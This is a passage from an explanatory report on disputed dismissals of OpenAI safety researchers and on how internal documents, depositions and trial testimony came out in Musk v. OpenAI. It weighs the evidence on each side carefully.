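OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and Greenblatt was working for METR, so it would be odd to dismiss Korbak merely for talking to them. If Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, that conversation was a breach only if Balesni went beyond what OpenAI had approved.

The reasons given are also hard to reconcile. Wang says her alleged offence was reading an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong. A jury might see this as a sign that the stated reason was a pretext, although the spokeswoman may have meant that OpenAI objected to something Wang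 did with the email.

Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing, and predicted that it would not. Making this offer would be a large risk for people who knew they had leaked secrets, because OpenAI might have evidence of the leak.

### The case for OpenAI

A company that suspects a leak about the design of its most valuable product has good reason to investigate. Other developers also guard this kind of information. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with METR staff because of the risk of leaks.

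Disappearing messages make such an investigation much harder because they destroy the record that could show whether someone shared a secret. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", which they are for protecting a conversation from hackers. An employer might reasonably lose trust in a researcher who used disappearing messages with a suspected leaker, even without proof that the researcher leaked anything. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved tool but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

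OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of criticism from these researchers. If it wanted to get rid of them for speaking out, it could have done so before Korbak became its contact for an investigation that was bound to embarrass it. It may also have legitimate reasons for keeping quiet now, since a detailed accusation could reveal the secret it is trying to protect or lead to a defamation suit.

An unspecified "breach of trust" is hard for outsiders to check, whereas they could in principle check a claim that Korbak sent a particular file on a particular day.

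### What each side accepts, and what records could settle

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their statements suggests:

- OpenAI fired all three after an internal investigation.
- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation.
- Korbak used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt.
- Wang had access to an executive's email.
- The researchers had raised safety concerns inside the company before it fired them.
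- OpenAI should work with outside assessors and keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring.

They disagree about these points:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they give confidential information to outsiders? | No | They mishandled sensitive information; it has not said publicly what each of them shared | The copy of the proposal that Balesni shared, surviving messages, screenshots from the phone checks |
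| Did OpenAI approve their outside contacts? | Yes, board members and executives knew | Signal was not approved | The permission Balesni received, Korbak's instructions, the policy in force that summer |
| What did Wang do wrong? | She opened one email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem | Access logs, her request to remove the access, her report of the mistake |
| Was there a further breach? | OpenAI has never identified one to them in writing | Yes | The investigators' report and its attachments |
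| Why did OpenAI fire them? | For their safety work and their contact with outside experts | For breaking its rules | Messages among the people who made the decision, drafts of the dismissal notices |

OpenAI holds most of these records, but Balesni may have kept the version of the proposal he shared, and Greenblatt may have a copy. Anyone who expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records, so once a side expected one, it could not safely leave automatic deletion on for messages about the dispute.

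Some of the most useful evidence may concern how OpenAI treated other employees. The investigators questioned employees besides the three. If OpenAI found that another employee had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt but kept that person on, it would need to explain the different treatment. Its account would look much stronger if it also dismissed people who had never criticised its safety work.

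OpenAI's lawyers would also test the researchers' accounts. Korbak wrote on 8 October that he had received no details of what he had said or done. He later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had complained of unsanctioned channels and disappearing messages. He may mean only that nobody pointed to a particular message, but a lawyer would ask him about the apparent inconsistency at a deposition.

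### Whether the law protects them

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said soon after the dismissals that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan also concluded that the researchers probably wouldn't qualify as protected whistleblowers. That conclusion seems right for anything they told Greenblatt or METR.

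Korbak says he believes OpenAI fired him for concerns he had been raising for months about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. If he raised them with managers, California law could protect him. All three worked on safety and may well be covered employees under SB 53. A proposal that the industry should avoid certain designs might not be protected, because it is closer to a policy argument than a report of danger. An email warning that a particular OpenAI model was becoming too hard to monitor, and explaining how this could lead to mass casualties, would be more likely to qualify.

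If a court found that such a report contributed to the dismissals, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. The unspecified breach would then become the main issue in the case, and the company would have to say what it was.

### The letter from House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar of Texas said after the first reports that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

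The lawmakers also wanted Altman to pledge not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and OpenAI to promise to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. The whistleblower pledge would go well beyond current law if it covered information shared with private groups.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly as of early December, though it may have replied privately. An answer might not reveal much, since Representative Casar (2026) wrote in an earlier follow-up letter that OpenAI had answered his first questions by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and published reports. OpenAI could also simply answer no to the question about other dismissals, because it denies firing anyone for raising concerns. The lawmakers would learn more by asking how many employees OpenAI had investigated for mishandling information since 2024,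 and what had happened to each of them.

### No public lawsuit or settlement

As of early December 2026, none of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI or announced a settlement, and no complaint to an agency is public. Two months of silence means little, because they have until at least the autumn of 2028 to sue for retaliation under California law. They may also have signed arbitration agreements.

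California's attorney general could obtain some of the records first, through his own suit against OpenAI. His lawyers could argue that messages about the researchers' warnings are relevant to his claims about the company's culture, although the reason the researchers were dismissed is less relevant to the suit.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that these are short pilots, that the assessors cannot use OpenAI's Slack, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The researchers regard this as a retreat from Altman's September pledge of access like an employee's.

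The terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, also bar it from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### The executive dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, and The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal on 10 February. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that favours state AI laws, summarised her warnings in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT because she thought it would harm users. She also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

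OpenAI said it dismissed the employee for sex discrimination against a colleague. She denies discriminating against anyone, and OpenAI denies that her departure was related to the concerns she raised.

Her case depends on different evidence from the researchers' case. Investigators would want to know who accused her, when, and whether anyone else saw the alleged conduct. An accusation made before she objected to adult mode would be hard to dismiss as a pretext, while a later one would look more suspicious but could still be true. She could also be right about the product and have treated a colleague unfairly.

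### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave. He had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and, after a serious security incident, sent it to board members. OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board. He says it then searched for a reason to fire him and settled on a document he had shared with outsiders, which he says contained nothing confidential. He also says OpenAI told him outright that it would not have fired him without the memo.

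OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Reuters has since reported, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), that he warned colleagues in 2023 that the Chinese authorities might gain access to OpenAI's technology. This supports his claim that he raised security concerns, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired him.

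His most important claim is that a manager made the remark about the memo. If he could prove it, he would have something close to an admission, whereas Korbak, Balesni and Wang have to infer OpenAI's motive from its timing and its vague explanations.

### Do the three cases show a pattern?

In all three cases, OpenAI dismissed people who had challenged it over safety or security, cited misconduct, and denied that their concerns were the reason. The people it dismissed dispute this. No court or agency has publicly ruled on any of the dismissals, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

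The resemblance between these cases is a good reason to investigate. The cases of Aschenbrenner and the three researchers are especially similar because both involve material shared with outside experts. But these cases became news partly because the people were critics, and newspapers would probably not cover the firing of an OpenAI engineer who mishandled files and had no views on safety. Izmailov faced the same accusation as Aschenbrenner and does not appear to have claimed that OpenAI was punishing him for a safety warning.

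OpenAI has not published the total number of people it has dismissed on similar grounds, which would help show whether critics were dismissed at a higher rate than other employees. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's employees openly criticise its approach to safety. If the company fired thirty people for mishandling information and three were critics, critics were dismissed at the same rate as everyone else. If it fired only four and three were critics, chance would be a poor explanation.

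Critics could make up a high share of those dismissed even without retaliation. Safety researchers work with outside organisations more than most employees do, so they have more opportunities to break rules about sharing information, especially if the rules are unclear. Testing for retaliation would require comparing the dismissed critics with colleagues who had similar outside contacts and broke the same rules but had kept quiet about safety.

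## How Musk v. OpenAI brought internal documents and depositions into the open

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced more sworn evidence about disagreements inside the company than any employee's complaint has, though no current employee was among those suing. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He claimed that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. To prove that, he needed records of what those leaders had promised and how their colleagues had seen them behave.

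### Why employees' disputes became relevant

In federal discovery, a party can demand only material relevant to a claim or defence in the case. Musk's claims made OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff relevant in two ways.

One of Musk's claims was breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for something other than its purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose was safe AI that benefits humanity, so a researcher's complaint that products came before safety could help show that the company had abandoned that purpose. Musk also claimed fraud, which made the honesty of Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, an issue in the case. Some of Altman's colleagues had accused him of lying.

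In July 2025, Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who handled discovery disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. He agreed that they were relevant to the charitable trust and fraud claims, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*. He also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman. Musk had to produce documents too, to support his claim that OpenAI had broken a contract with him, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

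### From the first filing to the Oakland trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June. He sued again in federal court on 5 August. Musk's 83-page *Complaint* (2024) included claims of fraud and racketeering.

By March 2025, before it was narrowed, the case had grown to twenty-six claims, some of them under antitrust law, and Musk's own AI company, xAI, had joined him as a plaintiff. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but offered an early trial. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims in April. It accused Musk of using "every tool available to harm" the company and asked for an injunction against further interference, NBC Los Angeles reported.

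In May 2025 the judge dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract but let him argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. In January 2026 she sent Musk's claims of fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust to trial and narrowed the case against Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime investor, as MLex reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

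Musk wanted as much as $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the restructuring. OpenAI said his real aim was to hurt a competitor of xAI (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes both positions). The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and ended on 18 May, when the jury found he had sued too late.

### Emails attached to the pleadings

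A plaintiff can attach documents to a complaint, and the public can usually read them as soon as the court dockets them. In November 2024, Musk filed an amended complaint with emails from OpenAI's early years among himself, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then research director and later chief scientist. Musk didn't need discovery to get this first batch because he had sent or received the emails himself.

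OpenAI's founders put their doubts about one another in writing six years before the board removed Altman. In a September 2017 email, Sutskever wrote on behalf of himself and Brockman that they feared Musk could end up with absolute control of artificial general intelligence. He also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

OpenAI responded by publishing its own selection of emails on its website in March and December 2024. They showed Musk supporting a for-profit company and seeking control of it. The selection overlaps with Musk's, but the two give rather different impressions of who wanted to abandon the nonprofit model.

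### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the court to accept an amicus brief from twelve people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024. Most had held jobs in AI safety or policy, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025). The group included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

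The former employees argued that the nonprofit's control of the business had been a condition of their working there. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* recounts that OpenAI had used this control to recruit people who worried about safety, and that some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic. They said that if the nonprofit lost control, as OpenAI then planned, the company could no longer credibly keep its promise to help a safety-conscious rival instead of competing with it. Shareholders would have a strong reason to want the company to race the rival, perhaps cutting corners on safety.

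This is a strong argument about incentives, but it helped Musk less than it might seem to, because he had to prove what OpenAI had promised him and the argument was about what OpenAI had told its staff.

Todor Markov, one of the twelve, added a three-page sworn declaration. He wrote that Altman's claim not to have known the terms of the exit agreements had convinced him that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees. Markov also came to believe that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff, while the charter placed no real check on the company's growth.

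Markov was a good witness to what Altman had told employees, but he inferred what Altman knew from Altman's signature on company documents, and his account of the charter's purpose was opinion. He had reasons to favor either side. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

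OpenAI did not comment directly on what Markov said about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its business would take the same legal form as xAI and Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. The reply did not address the complaint in the twelve's brief that the nonprofit would lose control of the business.

Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote in a footnote to her ruling on the motions to dismiss, reproduced in the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so extra facts from outsiders are of little use.

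She had earlier accepted briefs from Delaware's attorney general and from Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Encode filed while she was deciding whether to halt the restructuring, a decision in which courts consider the public interest. The timing may explain the different treatment, as the forum post suggests.

The court refused Lessig's request without ruling on whether Markov had told the truth. The proposed brief is still public in the court's file, attached to the request. But the declaration never became evidence, and OpenAI's lawyers had no occasion to cross-examine Markov about it. For a court to weigh an employee's account, one of the parties generally has to call the employee as a witness or file the employee's declaration with a motion.

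### How protective orders and sealing work

Under a typical protective order, whoever hands over a document or gives a deposition can label it confidential without asking the judge first. The strictest label, "attorneys' eyes only", generally keeps the material from the opposing party as well as the public. OpenAI had reason to use this label because Musk was running a rival company, xAI. The other side can challenge a label, and whoever applied it must then justify it.

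Documents are harder to keep secret once they are filed in court. To use an opponent's confidential document in the federal courts of Northern California, a lawyer files a redacted copy for the public and a complete copy under seal. The opponent then has seven days to explain why the redacted passages should stay secret. If the court rejects the explanation, the passages become public.

A judge deciding whether to seal a document weighs the harm from disclosure against the public's interest in seeing what courts base their decisions on. A company needs "compelling reasons" to seal documents closely tied to the merits, such as evidence for a summary judgment motion, but only "good cause" to seal those from a routine discovery dispute. A genuine trade secret is often a compelling reason. The Ninth Circuit held in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006) that embarrassment or the prospect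 of more lawsuits is not by itself enough. An email that supports a summary judgment motion should therefore become public if it merely makes an executive look careless about safety.

Both the parties and outsiders can ask a judge to unseal a document. An outsider, such as a newspaper, a nonprofit or a litigant in another case, usually asks to intervene for that purpose alone. A request is most likely to succeed when it names particular filings and explains why the public needs them, since a judge can more easily reject a request to unseal everything.

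Some judges give extra weight to public safety when deciding whether to seal court records. In a 2024 order, Judge William Alsup, a colleague of Gonzalez Rogers on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, warned lawyers that he would seal information about potential hazards to the public "only for the most compelling reason". He also required them to point out any such passage in a request to seal. His order did not bind Gonzalez Rogers, but a reporter trying to unseal a safety test could cite it as a sensible approach.

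The summary judgment motions made a great deal of evidence public in Musk's case. OpenAI (2025) filed its motion on 17 October, with a redacted version for the public. In early January 2026, thousands of pages of evidence were unsealed. According to Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), they included partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

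Arguments over secrecy continued until the trial. Gonzalez Rogers's order *Motions in Limine and Daubert Motion* (2026) was mainly about what the jury could hear, but it also dealt with requests to seal. Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported that she closed a hearing to the public on 13 April without giving a reason.

### Sutskever's memo to the board

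In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever, then a director and chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and used disappearing email because he feared a leak. He later testified that he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

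Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025 about his memo, which was by then Exhibit 19. A forum user later posted selected pages of the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. The pages show how much a document's weight can change when lawyers ask its writer where he got his information.

Sutskever testified that the independent directors asked him for the memo after he had discussed Altman with them. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who had asked whether Sutskever had screenshots, but it might have come from all three. He believed the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year.

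He also said most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then went through the memo with him and asked whom else he had spoken to.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he had checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the DSB, a board that reviewed models before release | Murati | He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the board |
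| Altman had to leave Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, over similar behaviour | Murati, who was repeating what OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap had told her | He had not asked Lightcap |
| Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe | Murati | He had not asked Brockman |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for criticising him | Material that included Murati's written review of Altman | He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
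| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience, at least in part | He was directly involved |

When asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several people, but he did not know whether they had.

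The claim about the DSB matters most for safety, but it is among those he was least able to support. He said he had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman favoured sending GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB for review, but in hindsight his knowledge was second-hand. He did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

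Eddy did not show that the memo was wrong. Murati was involved in some of these events herself, and her screenshots were records from the time. But readers have reason, as the directors did, to treat most of the memo as Murati's evidence in Sutskever's words, and not to count the two as independent witnesses to the same facts.

Sutskever also had a financial interest in OpenAI. He thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, and he still held equity that had grown in value since he left in 2024. His lawyer would not let him say how much it was worth. A stake like that would normally incline a witness to protect the company, so his criticism of Altman is somewhat more credible and his concessions to OpenAI's lawyer are somewhat less credible.

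### How the testimony became public

Sutskever's lawyers labelled the deposition "attorneys' eyes only" when it began and kept the marked copy of the memo when it ended. The other lawyers had three days to return their copies, though OpenAI's lawyers wanted to discuss keeping one.

The judges then became involved in a dispute over a second memo. Sutskever had written a similar document about Brockman, and he testified that various lawyers had copies. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, complained that he had learned only that day that Sutskever's side had it. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's team had known the memo existed and had never asked for it.

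Hixson sided with Musk. He wrote that the public knew only that the memo had deleted itself, so Musk's team had no basis to know that a copy survived. He ordered Sutskever to hand it over and to answer questions about his equity at a second deposition, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).

Sutskever objected that the order violated his financial privacy and ignored an agreement about what he had to produce. Musk asked the court to hold Sutskever in contempt. Hixson declined because his order had set no firm deadline, but he gave Sutskever until 5 November (CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*). Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on 31 October (MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk*, 2025).

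By early November parts of the first deposition were online. Mowshowitz credited The Information with reporting it. The posted copy has 27 of at least 353 numbered pages, including the exchanges about the Brockman memo, the equity and the proper scope of the questions. The selection strongly suggests that lawyers had attached these pages to court papers in the discovery dispute. If so, Sutskever's resistance to handing over the Brockman memo helped to publicise his testimony about the other memo.

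In October he would not give the value of his vested OpenAI shares, but evidence unsealed in January put it at about $4 billion at the time of Altman's removal, Heath wrote.

### Exhibits at the trial

Gonzalez Rogers made the trial unusually easy to follow. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day. She allowed no photographs or recordings, but the public could listen live on the court's YouTube channel from 4 May, according to the court's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026).

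A document reached the public this way only if it was on a party's exhibit list and the judge admitted it, or the parties agreed it was admissible. The parties could also use depositions at trial, and jurors heard from Murati this way, by video. Exhibits relevant to the lawsuit were not always important to the public. According to AI Law Wiki, those released in the first week included OpenAI's founding emails from 2015 and receipts for Tesla cars.

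### What the lawyers left out

Each side had 24 hours to present its case, including opening and closing arguments, so its lawyers had to leave out most of what they had collected and kept what helped their client. Musk's lawyers had reason to look for evidence that OpenAI had neglected safety, but not to ask whether xAI had done worse. OpenAI's lawyers had the opposite incentive. An employee's warning that helped neither side could easily remain undisclosed.

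Before Sutskever's deposition, Molo's team highlighted passages in the exhibits it would show him, and OpenAI's lawyer objected that her copies had no highlighting. In the posted excerpt, Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and bring Altman back, but the text breaks off before Sutskever answers. Near the end, Microsoft's lawyer objected that a question breached the protective order. Molo withdrew the question, and it is missing from the posted copy.

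Much of the evidence stayed private even after the trial. Authors and publishers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Nadella and OpenAI's corporate representative. On 21 May 2026, three days after the verdict, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). She thought they might show OpenAI had been inconsistent about how commercial its work was. The plaintiffs would not have needed the order if the complete transcripts had been public.

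### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI also used discovery to demand information from outside groups. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to an October NBC News report. One was Encode, whose brief Gonzalez Rogers had accepted. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

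Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He said that several groups had begun campaigning against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had supported Musk in court. He said OpenAI therefore wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded their organisations and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so.

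OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was paying for a brief filed against it. The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because Musk's suit did not concern that bill. Calvin said he did not hand over the documents.

A group that receives such a subpoena can object in writing, usually within 14 days. The company must then drop the demand or ask a judge to enforce it. Even a successful objection may cost a small nonprofit a lot in legal fees. A judge could also order the group to hand over messages from former employees, because conversations with an advocacy group generally lack the legal privilege that protects conversations with one's own lawyer.

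## What witnesses in Musk v. OpenAI said about safety practices

Jurors in the Oakland trial heard about OpenAI's safety practices mostly from people who had left the company. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified in person, as did Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Mira Murati, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley appeared only in video excerpts from their depositions, so no one could ask them new questions at trial.

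### The judge's warning

Before the jurors came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, particularly Musk's, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity's assets and unjustly enriched themselves. A juror who feared AI might have sided against OpenAI regardless of what its leaders had promised Musk. Federal rules let a judge exclude evidence when the risk of such prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof.

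Lawyers could still ask whether OpenAI had skipped a safety review, because that was relevant to its mission and Altman's honesty. Whether the model could have hurt anyone was much less relevant.

Despite the warning, Musk used a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) to tell jurors that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as the following year, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and expert witness for Musk, said that competition to build AGI could itself be a risk. He also listed harms including racial bias and psychological damage among chatbot users. These opinions about the industry don't help establish what happened inside OpenAI.

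### Altman's removal and return

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. Field writes in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) that Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo signed a document on 16 November naming Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board. The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

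Support for the board's decision to fire Altman collapsed over a weekend. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. He asked whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she answered that they were very bad. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee, and more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too.

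Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Toner and McCauley left the board. The staff's support for Altman is weak evidence that they thought he was honest, partly because OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* mentions this sale in its account of McCauley's testimony. She said the directors gave in once Microsoft was working to reinstate Altman and employees had begun to side with him.

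### Toner and McCauley on what the board knew

Toner, who had also testified to the Senate in 2024, said on video that no single event had caused the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that the directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Toner said the process began when Sutskever confided his own worries. According to Field, she also said that what Sutskever and Murati told the board had materially added to its concerns.

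Jurors watched McCauley's deposition on 7 May. She had joined the board in 2018, hopeful about a structure meant to let the nonprofit resist pressure from investors. That structure depended on Altman to keep the directors informed, and she no longer thought he did. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. She said Altman's behaviour had caused repeated crises and that others had begun to copy his dishonesty.

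Her examples included the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Altman had not told the board about in advance. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about this, The Standard reported. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account matches those of two directors without such ties to him.

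McCauley also accused Altman of lying to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board after Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley wasn't part of that conversation, so although she knew whether she had wanted Toner removed, she had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman said.

The two directors had firsthand knowledge of what Altman told the board and of their own reasons for dismissing him. They relied largely on executives for information about events inside the company, including its safety reviews. McCauley mentioned receiving dozens of pages of examples from Sutskever. Most of that material had come from Murati.

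OpenAI's lawyers had looked for weaknesses in the board well before the trial. In Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, one of them, Sarah Eddy, asked him about Toner's article, which he remembered as praising Anthropic. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. Eddy also brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder with personal links to Anthropic's founders.

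Sutskever also said that the board had rushed the process leading to Altman's dismissal because it was inexperienced. He recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. Toner replied, in substance, that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think this was such a case. His answers are a serious criticism of the board's judgement, but they do little to contradict its complaint that Altman withheld information.

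### Murati on Altman's candour

Unlike the outside directors, Murati had worked with Altman every day. In a recording that jurors saw on 6 May, she complained of his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had set executives against one another, undermined her in her job and at times deceived her.

In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, she says that Altman was "creating chaos". Bloomberg also quotes the phrase but reports that she was describing Musk. This is probably a mistake, since Musk had left the board in 2018 and her other complaints were about Altman. It would be worth checking the transcript before quoting the remark.

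A list of complaints she wrote on 30 September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, supports part of her account. She apparently gave it to Altman. In it she described "constant panic" and priorities that kept changing, and recorded his view that it didn't matter how OpenAI reached its target of $100 million in revenue. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but it did not exist when she wrote the list, so she can't have invented the complaints to help it. In the passages Field quotes, she complains about management and does not say that OpenAI neglected a safety test.

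Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". She also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Toner was scathing about Murati, who had supplied much of the material against Altman yet showed no interest in telling her own team so. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind". Field thinks that Murati's documents mostly confuse her story. But her support for Altman's return is weak evidence that he had told her the truth, because an executive can consistently believe that her boss lies and that the company would collapse without him.

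### Sutskever on his reasons

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. He confirmed that he wrote the memo about Altman and said he had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year before the board acted. He said he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Murati gave a similar explanation, and neither withdrew their criticism.

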